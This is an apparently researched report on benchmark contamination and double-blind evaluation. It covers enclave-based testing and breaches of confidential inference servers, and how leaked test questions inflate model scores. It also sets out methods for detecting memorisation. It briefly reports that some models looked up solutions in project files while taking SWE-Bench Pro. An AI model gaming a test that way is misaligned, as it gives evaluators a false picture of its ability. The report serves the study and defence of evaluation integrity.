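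A security monitoring system at MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, kept some data that the company had undertaken not to keep. It copied web addresses out of some requests, including zero-retention requests, stored them in logs and visited some of them. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached third parties, and it switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed were affected. Evaluators who send questions through an API worry about accidents like this, in which a tool built for a legitimate purpose retains data without anyone intending to steal it.

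The campaign's fake keys can expose a thief who tries to use one, but not a developer that adds the prompts to its training data and never uses the key. The results therefore show that retention promises can fail without the provider's knowledge, but they don't measure how often developers train on test questions.

One of the removed providers apparently used enclaves. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named the three companies, but *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) identifies one as Phala, which runs all its models in enclaves. The breached server ran in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller, who reviews such systems as a volunteer, concludes that the enclave should have stopped the attack if used properly.

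A separate break-in the same month is more troubling for the double-blind method, because the flaw was in software running inside the enclave. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program the company uses to run models. Although the hardware worked as intended, on 8 November the intruder could have observed users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

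According to Miller, teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had published reviews of every version of that software since July. In August its reviewers noted that some of SGLang's control functions required no password, but they missed the two steps that the attacker later used. Publishing source code allows such reviews but doesn't ensure that they find everything, and in the pilot even AVERI couldn't inspect part of the corresponding code. However, an outside attacker would have had far fewer chances against the pilot's enclave, which served two known parties for a single evaluation, than against NEAR AI's, which accepted requests from the public every day.

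### What a stronger version would need

Independent verification is probably the easiest improvement. CENSUS checked the processor's attestations on Google's machines against Intel's public certificates, without using a verification service. An evaluator that did the same would no longer depend on Google's signature, though it would still depend on Intel's. For the GPU, CENSUS used NVIDIA's online service, which doesn't add another party to trust because the evaluator already has to trust NVIDIA.

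To make its builds reproducible, Google would have to keep its signing keys out of the build process and publish its firmware's source code. It would also have to rewrite the closed parts of its model code using public functions, or let a reviewer trusted by both sides read them under a confidentiality agreement. Trask and colleagues say they intend to return to the build, verification and model-code problems in future work.

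A neutral host would do most to restore the collusion argument, because the developer would again need an accomplice. Trask and colleagues used Microsoft's cloud as the host in their 2024 trial with Anthropic and UK AISI, but that trial tested GPT-2, whose weights anyone can download. With a current Gemini model, Google would have to put the weights on a competitor's or a government's machines, where the physical attacks would threaten the weights as well as the questions. This would also give up something Trask and colleagues list as an advantage of the method, that developers can keep their weights on their own infrastructure. The choice of host determines who bears the remaining risk, and in the pilot the evaluators bore nearly all of it.

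Better physical protection could make that choice less important. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than a hundred researchers and engineers on how to verify claims about AI systems. It concludes that attestations alone are unlikely to be enough against an adversary that has a state's resources and controls the data centre. It recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering, along with evidence that does not depend on the chip's own signature, such as measurements of a machine's power use. If the evaluator had inspected a sealed enclosure, the developer could go on hosting the test and the evaluator would have some evidence that nobody had opened the machine.

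## How test questions leak and are memorised

An enclave protects test questions while a model is answering them, but questions can reach a developer's training data long before a test begins. The best-documented leaks happened that way. Trask and colleagues cite 2024 work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. How much a double-blind evaluation helps depends on where such leaks come from and how training on a leaked question affects a model.

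### Routes into the training data

Test questions leak most obviously through publication, since researchers often post a benchmark's questions and answers online. In 2024, Riddell, Ni and Cohan looked for signs of leakage in HumanEval and MBPP, two public collections of short programming exercises. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that they found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Leakage would produce such a gap, but it would also appear if common exercises were easier.

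Some benchmarks are built from material that was already public. SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, takes its tasks from the history of open-source software projects, so the correct answer to each task is already in a project's published code. A developer could delete every copy of the benchmark from its training data and still train on the answers.

Test questions can also leak when logs of earlier evaluations end up in training data. The double-blind method is designed to prevent this kind of leak, but there is less evidence that it happens. Trask and colleagues argue that contracts and zero-logging systems could fail to keep test questions out of later training runs, but they give no example of a benchmark that leaked this way. The prompts that Dragos planted did not test for it either.

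*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 new programming tasks written by working engineers. To limit contamination, 76 of the tasks are hidden and only 24 are public. The evaluation comprised 3,495 runs, almost exactly five runs of every task on each of seven models, so the models must have worked on the hidden tasks too. Several of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are proprietary, so their developers, or the cloud companies that host the models for them, have presumably received all 76 hidden tasks. The tasks will stay out of training only if those companies discard them.

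Such logs are less useful for training because they contain the questions but not the answer key, which stays with the evaluator. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Jiang and colleagues that compared training on questions alone with training on questions and answers. The significant gains came when the answers were included. A developer could still get answers from a stronger model or a paid expert. It would hardly need to for a safety benchmark such as AILuminate, because the developer already knows what a safe response to a dangerous request looks like.

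The people who write the questions can also leak them. MLCommons obtained AILuminate's prompts from several outside suppliers. According to Trask and colleagues, the suppliers' contracts required confidentiality and imposed "origination requirements", presumably to stop them from recycling old material. A supplier that also sold training data to developers could reuse a prompt, or a close variant of it, without noticing. This risk is plausible, but Trask and colleagues do not measure it.

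Finally, questions can leak from one model to another. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and a model that has memorised a benchmark can write out its questions. OpenAI has shown that leading models can reproduce parts of SWE-bench. It is much less clear whether such text reaches other developers' training data often enough to matter.

### What repeated copies do to a small model

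Outsiders who study a commercial model do not know how often a question appeared in its training data. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, in five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training data. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics, and its test set contains 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They kept the total amount of text constant for each model size, at 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), so each copy of the test set replaced an equal amount of ordinary web text.

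With up to about 10 copies of the test set in their training data, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. Near 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest one's. An accidental leak would rarely come close to that share.

Schaeffer and colleagues then made two altered versions of the test. One reworded the problems but kept their numbers and logic, while the other changed only the numbers, and therefore the answers. Scores collapsed on both. No model solved more than 0.04% of the altered problems (two in 5,000), whether it had seen the original test 316 times or never. The contaminated models had learned to recite the solutions but had gained no measurable mathematical skill from them.

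Memorisation began well before it showed in the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the reference solution. After training on a single copy, almost all the models had a lower loss than the researchers estimate any amount of computing power could achieve with clean data. That estimate comes from extending a fitted curve indefinitely, so it is less certain than the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge a possible conflict with earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who called word-for-word memorisation from a single exposure an "illusion".

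The loss can fall without any rise in the score because a model has to get a long run of tokens right to recite a solution. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99% and chooses at random according to those probabilities, it has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens and only a 2% chance of reproducing 400. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token *t* by the formula

*L*<sub>t</sub> ≈ *E* + *A* · *t*<sup>−α</sup>

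where *E* is a floor that never goes away and the second term shrinks as the model gets further into a solution it recognises. The probability of reciting all *T* tokens is exp(−(*L*<sub>1</sub> + … + *L*<sub>T</sub>)). If *E* is above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If *E* is near zero and α is 1 or less, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. With enough copies α rises above 1. The sum then stays finite however long the solution is, and the model has a fair chance of reciting it to the end.

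In the main experiment, the models always chose the most likely token, which makes it easier to recite memorised text. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled tokens at random instead, the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies of the test fell by a factor of about 40, to the level of models that had never been trained on it.

Training on fresh text also weakens a model's memory of the test. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text without adding more copies of the MATH test. This lowered the loss on MATH for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones. The extra text began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter model. Further training on MATH's official practice problems, which are separate from the test, lowered the loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies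 and raised it for those that had seen more. Both results concern loss, so they do not show how many points a contaminated model's score would fall.

### What carries over to frontier models

The largest model in this experiment had 344 million parameters, while Trask and colleagues write of frontier models with trillions. The experiment is still better evidence about cause and effect than a commercial model's high score on a familiar test, because only the number of copies differed among models of the same size. The commercial model may just be good at the subject. Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies, but a rise from almost zero to the maximum score is too large to be due to chance.

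The thresholds may not apply to frontier models. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that a frontier model might need far fewer than 100. But the larger models also lost the advantage more readily when they trained on fresh text, and developers train frontier models on enormous amounts of it. Nobody can tell from models this small which effect would be stronger at thousands of times the size.

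A more basic limit is that the small models could hardly do any mathematics, so they had to recite a solution or fail. A frontier model can solve many problems by reasoning. For the rest, it may need to remember only a hint, such as the name of a function or the key step of a proof, and rewording the question would not remove that advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues say their experiments cannot show how memory and reasoning interact at that scale. Evidence about that has to come from frontier models, and SWE-bench provides some.

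### How much a partial leak adds to a score

Leaks seldom cover a whole benchmark, and a model may not remember every question it has trained on. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 60%, that 20% of the questions have leaked, and that it answers 95% of the leaked ones correctly. Its expected score is

0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 95% = 48% + 19% = 67%.

If *m* is again the leaked share, *g* the accuracy on fresh questions and *a* the accuracy on leaked ones, the leak adds *m*(*a* − *g*) to the score. Here that is 0.20 × 35, or 7 percentage points.

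Anyone who knew *m* and *a* could correct the score, but outsiders usually know neither. With the same score of 67% and the same 95% accuracy on leaked questions, the true accuracy would be about 64% if a tenth of the test had leaked and 55% if three tenths had. The model could therefore be better or worse than a competitor that scored 60% without any leaked questions.

A leak raises a model's score most on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If a question is so badly made that hardly anyone could answer it without having seen the solution, a model that has memorised the solution gains almost the full mark. SWE-bench Verified contains many such questions.

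### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench appeared in 2023. In each task, the model receives the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects as it stood before a particular fix, along with the original report of the problem, and has to write its own fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that accompanied the real one, as well as older tests that check that everything else still works. The model does not see any of these tests. Many tasks proved unfair or unclear, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Scores on it became a standard part of model announcements.

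Eighteen months later OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

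That percentage applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, or 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose them because a strong model kept failing them, and such tasks are the most likely to be faulty. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. That is well above the 5 to 10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

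In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not give. One task came from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description did not mention that name, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. For example, the description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covered one fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

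A model that has memorised the original fix can pass such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI traces that detail to Django's release notes, which were already public, so keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented the leak.

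If memory accounted for all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the score on a 500-task test, slightly more than the total improvement over the previous six months. OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 it attributes to memory, and a capable model could have guessed some of the missing names.

OpenAI also tested directly for memorisation in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in the benchmark, GPT-5 questioned each model over up to 15 turns, varying its approach, to see what the model could recall. GPT-5 had been given the reference fix and might have revealed it, so a second model checked the strongest cases of apparent memorisation for such leaks.

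All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact change to a Django login function. The prompt had quoted part of the description, about what should happen when the username is missing, but the model also supplied the check for a missing password, which the prompt had not mentioned.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment there word for word.
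- Gemini 3 Flash, which received only a task's identifier, gave details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

These examples show that all three developers had trained on at least some of the material, but not always how they got it. The identifier that Gemini received includes the number of the original change on GitHub, the site that hosts Django's code, so the model could have learned the fix from the project or from a copy of the benchmark. OpenAI also does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so nobody can use the formula above to correct the models' scores.

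*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examines the link between faulty tests and memory in another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. It found that 25 of the benchmark's 98 graded stages had tests that depended on a name or file path the model could not infer. Parts of the software with such tests failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without them. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of models largely unchanged, but Ding concludes that such tests favour models that reproduce the original project's names. In four more benchmarks, the problem seemed to depend on how the tasks were built. It affected a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, and almost none where someone had checked the tasks or written them to match the tests.

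### Where the benchmark and its successor stand

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder test from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

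OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of those tasks too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher, working from a review by AI agents, judged 200 of them broken, and engineers who reviewed tasks separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks could not be solved.

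OpenAI dropped SWE-Bench Pro because of broken tasks, whereas leakage had been a main reason for dropping its predecessor. In February, OpenAI had found some memorisation of SWE-Bench Pro, but the cases were rarer and milder than with the predecessor, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Developers have since become less confident. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published the model's score on the public tasks with a note about evidence of memorisation. Anthropic also published scores for Claude Opus 4.7, with a footnote saying that its screening had flagged some of the problems in both benchmarks.

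No single test has replaced SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI did not name a successor. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced it in its coding index in mid-June with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. The firm made the change because some models had looked up the solutions in the projects' files while taking SWE-Bench Pro.

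### What an enclave can do about leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified scores would be just as inflated if the test were run inside Google's enclave. The enclave would hide the questions from the developer, but encryption cannot remove answers that are already in the model's weights.

The enclave also does not reduce contamination in the first score on a fresh set of questions. The developer has finished training the model's weights before the test begins, so questions that arrive through an API that day cannot have been in the training data. They can only contaminate models trained later. In Isaac and colleagues' comparison with a student and an exam paper, the enclave stops the paper from reaching next year's students. Trask and colleagues similarly describe the benefit as preventing leaks from evaluations into future training runs.

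That is still valuable to anyone who maintains a benchmark, because good questions are expensive and developers release new models every few months. Suppose each test through an API carried a 2% risk of leaking the questions. After 20 tests, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. If an enclave reduced the risk to 0.1% per test, that chance would fall to about 2%. The real risks are unknown, and for a deliberate leak they depend on who controls the enclave, but the calculation shows how a small risk builds up over a benchmark's life. An evaluator could also compare successive models on the same questions without wondering whether the newer one had trained on them.

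The reserve set mattered as much as the enclave, because whether questions are clean before a test depends on their history. No model had ever processed the reserve prompts, so they could not have leaked through the logs of an earlier test. MLCommons had not published them, and its suppliers wrote them for the benchmark, so Gemini had no equivalent of Django's public code to learn from. If AVERI had used the public half of AILuminate instead, the enclave would have worked just as well, but nobody could have ruled out that Gemini had trained on the prompts.

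The reserve set gave less protection against the suppliers. The company that wrote a prompt may still have it on file even if no model has processed it, and only a contract keeps it from going anywhere else. AVERI and MLCommons also hold copies that only contracts protect. An evaluator can also leak questions in its own report if it quotes them to show the developer what went wrong.

Less is known about the history of the Singaporean prompts. OpenMined describes both sets as reserved and non-public, but Trask and colleagues say only of the MLCommons set that no model had ever processed its prompts. If Singapore's institute had earlier sent its questions to a Gemini model through the API, Google could have had a copy before the enclave started.

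The AILuminate prompts from the pilot no longer meet that stronger description either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has answered them. Whether MLCommons can keep treating them as unseen depends on how much it trusts the enclave where the model answered them.

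## How leaks are detected when neither side sees everything

A leak leaves traces in the training data and in the model trained on it. The developer has both, while an outside evaluator usually has only the test questions and the model's answers. Some methods for detecting contamination need more of this material in one place than others, and a double-blind test deliberately keeps the developer's material separate from the evaluator's.

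### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers usually look for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both a question and a training document. Whoever runs the search needs both the questions and the training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why outsiders cannot simply rely on the developer to do it: filters have failed because of bugs, developers choose which benchmarks to check, and nobody else can verify the result.

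The search can also wrongly flag a question just because it quotes a public source. For example, SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia articles, overlaps with any training set that contains Wikipedia. The search also misses reworded questions.

The answers to a private test can also have been public all along, as SWE-bench's were, and a search for the test's questions will not reveal this. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a genomics test written from published case reports. A question may also ask a model to predict something that researchers discovered before the model's training ended. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only one, the direct leak of the questions. They reviewed 41 documents that report evaluations or describe how to run them, and none addressed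 all five.

### Asking a model to finish the question

Anyone who can use a model can test whether it completes a question whose ending it should not know. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

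The same test on newer problems makes memorisation the likely explanation. Qwen completed 20% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none of the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's release. This comparison is necessary because some endings are easy to guess. When given 80% of the text, Qwen completed five of the thirty 2025 problems and Llama completed three, although neither model could have seen them.

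A contaminated model can also pass the leak test. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined Aquila2-34B, whose developer had accidentally trained it on the whole test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. A word-for-word comparison found little, probably because the model had learned a reformatted copy. It kept writing "The answer is" where the benchmark has a row of hash signs before the answer.

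A completion test can show that a model has seen a question, but not how much that raised its score. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models sometimes gave wrong answers to questions that such a test had flagged as leaked. Removing the flagged questions raised some models' scores.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, use a newer method that does not require the model to recite anything. The model predicts a single token at chosen positions in a text, first without help and then after seeing extracts from three similar texts in the same dataset. The extracts tend to improve its predictions if the dataset is new to it, but more often disrupt a prediction that was already right if it has memorised the text. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse.

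This method worked well on 11 open models whose training data are public. Given one dataset a model had seen and one it had not, it ranked the seen one higher about 95% of the time, compared with 56 to 73% for three earlier methods that also use only a model's output. But it gave no clear result on five frontier models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied to the text instead of continuing it. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue it, but old public datasets scored about the same as new ones. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well without help that few predictions can change. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning weakened all ten detection methods tested, and that most did little better than guessing on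 models already trained to reason.

### The order test

Oren and colleagues developed a check with a known false-alarm rate. It works because the order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary. A model should not, on average, assign a higher probability to the published order than to any other unless it was trained on the benchmark file, in which case it may have memorised the order along with the questions.

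The simplest version calculates the log-probability of the whole file, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that exact text, and compares it with the figure for *m* random shuffles:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (*m* + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable, *p* is 0.01, meaning that an uncontaminated model would produce such a result only 1% of the time. Stronger evidence takes many more shuffles, and each one means running the model over the whole file again. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the file into blocks and compute for each block *i*

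*s*<sub>i</sub> = log *P*(published order) − average log *P*(shuffled orders).

For a model that never saw the file, these differences should average zero. A *t*-test shows whether their average is too far above zero to be due to chance.

To see how sensitive the test is, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included between 1 and 100 copies of each of ten test sets. The test detected every set with ten or more copies, with *p*-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three with a single copy. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models needed far more copies before their scores rose, so the test may detect a leak before it affects the score.

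When Oren and colleagues applied the test to well-known open models, they found little evidence of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used the test on multilingual benchmarks, flagged all but one of the open models it examined. But some of those benchmarks may not meet the test's assumption. XQuAD, for example, has several questions about each paragraph, and any model may predict them better when they are side by side. Oren and colleagues ran into this problem with MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They excluded 14 of its 57 files because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them.

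The test also works only if the questions had a fixed order that the model could have learned. Public benchmarks have one because everyone downloads the same file, but a model could learn a secret benchmark's order only if the complete file leaked. If single questions reached the training data from logs, in no fixed order, the test would miss the leak. A developer that shuffled a public benchmark before training on it would escape detection for the same reason.

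### What the study of 31 models measured

The finding about 31 models that Trask and colleagues cite is weaker than they suggest. Xu and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, and the share of five-token runs that the model completed exactly.

A model can also predict text well because the text is easy, so the researchers needed a baseline. They had ChatGPT reword every problem three times and measured how much worse each model did on the new wording. For example, one model completed 38.47% of the runs of text in the original problems and 21.52% in the reworded ones, a relative drop of 44%. The researchers then compared the drop on each benchmark's training problems with the drop on its test problems. A much larger drop on the training problems suggested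 that the model had trained on them.

About half of the models may have trained on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, which are published for that purpose. OpenAI reported using them for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues call the practice acceptable but object when developers don't disclose it, because that makes comparisons between models unfair. Their evidence about leaked test questions comes from individual cases, such as Qwen-1.8B, which correctly completed every sampled run of text in 25 of MATH's test problems. The method would also miss a model that had trained equally on the training and test problems, because the drops for the two sets would cancel out.

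Later evidence of leaked test questions is stronger but covers fewer models. It includes Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's probes of three commercial models on SWE-bench Verified. Neither study estimates what share of today's models trained on test questions.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) also alter the questions but need only the model's answers. They had copies of a model delete parts of 100 multiple-choice questions, rewrite what was left and add irrelevant text. The same model then answered from the combined results. Several models did better this way than when a single copy had passed on the question as fully as it could. Song and colleagues conclude that the fragments had triggered recall of the original questions. This evidence is indirect, because several damaged versions of a question may together preserve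 more of it than one imperfect version does.

### Old questions against new ones

Researchers can measure how inflated a model's score on a public benchmark is by comparing it with the model's score on new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. They paid people to write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers produced 2,108 problems, each with a specified number of solution steps. Checks for errors and quality left 1,375, and the researchers discarded another 170 so that the answers in the two sets would be of similar magnitude.

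They also tested whether the remaining 1,205 problems were as hard as the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models released before GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

The most affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no difference. But a small gap does not prove that nothing leaked. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If a model answers 95% of new questions correctly, leaking a fifth of the test can add at most one percentage point to its score. The comparison can detect leaks much better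 on a harder benchmark.

Several recent benchmarks include this comparison. *GIM* (2026) compares results on public and private questions across 47 model configurations. The two sets of results correlate at about 0.97, and no model does notably better on the public questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public part, a secret part and a reserve. For 13 models, scores on the public and secret parts differed by no more than 0.16 points. Since the benchmark was new, this mostly shows that the two parts are equally hard. If a later model does clearly better on the public part, it will be easier to recognise as contaminated.

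Without that kind of matching, a gap between public and secret scores is hard to interpret. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 secret ones. A leak would have raised scores on the public questions, so those questions were probably harder, which could have hidden a leak worth three or four points. *AusClinBench* warns that the comparison is not a test of contamination.

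### What blinding prevents and what an enclave allows

A developer can search its training data for a public benchmark. Anthropic could report that some SWE-Bench Pro problems had triggered its screening because it had the problems. In a double-blind test, the developer is not allowed to read the questions, so it cannot remove them from its training data, and the evaluator cannot search that data because it is not allowed to see it. Blinding therefore closes one route for leaks but prevents the usual search for leaks by other routes, such as a supplier selling the same prompt twice. Trask and colleagues do not mention this drawback.

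A canary string could make part of the search possible. The benchmark's owner puts this unique piece of text in every file, and OpenAI recommends that developers strictly filter out any data containing it. A developer can search for the string without knowing the questions, but the search misses any question that somebody copied without it.

An enclave could also make some checks easier. Most frontier developers reveal little or nothing about their models' token probabilities, which can expose proprietary information. Trask and colleagues list audits of these probabilities among the tests that require access to the weights. An enclave runs the real model, so a program approved by both sides could calculate the probabilities there and release only a summary, such as a *p*-value. This is an inference from the design, because the partners report no contamination check in the pilot. Such a program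 would allow the order test on public benchmarks, and comparisons of original and reworded items on secret ones. Wang and colleagues' results make it doubtful that these checks would reveal much about a frontier model.

Comparing old and new questions doesn't require probabilities, and AILuminate already has suitable prompts. An evaluator could run some of its public practice prompts alongside the reserve prompts and compare the rates of unsafe responses. If the model gave fewer unsafe responses to the practice prompts, its public score would overstate its safety. This would not be misconduct, since MLCommons publishes those prompts for practice, but buyers would want to know. The comparison would be valid only if the two sets were equally difficult.

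The overlap search could in principle also run in an enclave, although Trask and colleagues do not propose this. The evaluator would load its questions, and the developer would pass its training data through the enclave while an agreed program looked for matches. Only the questions would have to stay in memory. Wu and colleagues report that the largest Qwen training sets contain up to 36 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 144 terabytes, which a machine reading one gigabyte per second would finish in 40 hours.

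Trust would be a bigger obstacle than size. The attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the developer supplied all of its training data. A developer that had deliberately trained on the questions could leave out the file containing them, though one looking for an accidental leak would have no reason to omit anything. The two sides would also have to agree on who learns what. If the developer saw which documents matched, it would learn some of the questions. If the evaluator could search for any text, it could find out whether the developer had trained on a particular book. The safest arrangement would probably be a single search with a fixed set of questions, after which only the evaluator learns which ones to drop.

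### Replacing the questions

An evaluator can keep replacing the questions instead of looking for leaks. In *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues propose PeerBench, a system that retires a fixed share of its secret questions every round. It can publish the retired questions for research but never uses them for scoring again. LiveBench, an existing benchmark, adds new questions every month, but Wohnig and colleagues point out that it depends on a single team's willingness to continue.

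Good new questions are expensive. Zhang and colleagues kept only 57% of the problems they paid for, even though the problems were just school arithmetic. Replacing questions can also introduce new faults, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro. Software can generate some kinds of question at almost no cost. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that produces random calculations of any length, so the number of steps controls the difficulty. But a test made of such calculations measures little besides arithmetic.

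Keeping the difficulty constant is harder for other subjects. Suppose a benchmark replaces half its questions with new ones on which models score six percentage points higher. Every model's overall score will rise by three points even though no model has improved. Wohnig and colleagues call for adjusting scores so that rounds remain comparable. One way is to run an older model on both versions. Its weights have not changed, so any change in its score comes from the questions, apart from chance and any leak of the old ones. This works only while the older model remains available.

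An evaluator can also keep replacement problems ready. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to commercial models through their APIs. They thought developers were unlikely to train on the problems, but they held back a few finished ones in case the rest leaked.

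## Training for a known test without seeing its questions

New questions stop a model from scoring well by memorising old ones, but they are much less of an obstacle to a developer that knows what kind of questions to expect. Google DeepMind (2026) said when announcing the pilot that the enclave keeps evaluations where models cannot use them to "optimize performance ahead of testing". That is true of the prompts, but most of what a developer would need to prepare for AILuminate is public. MLCommons publishes the benchmark's 12 hazard categories, its rules for what counts as an acceptable response, and sample prompts. Without seeing the hidden test, a developer could hire people or use a language model to write thousands of similar prompts, then train its own model to answer them safely.

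### Semantic duplicates in an open training set

Training data can also contain lookalikes of test questions by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for them in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developer publishes its data. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from a test question but learning to solve it is enough to solve the question. The item may pose the same problem or a more general one, or supply the key insight. For example, one exercise in MBPP asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list. The training data contained a function that does this by a different method and with different names.

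The researchers searched a 1% sample of the data from the main stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program first picked out the training items closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site that runs programming contests.

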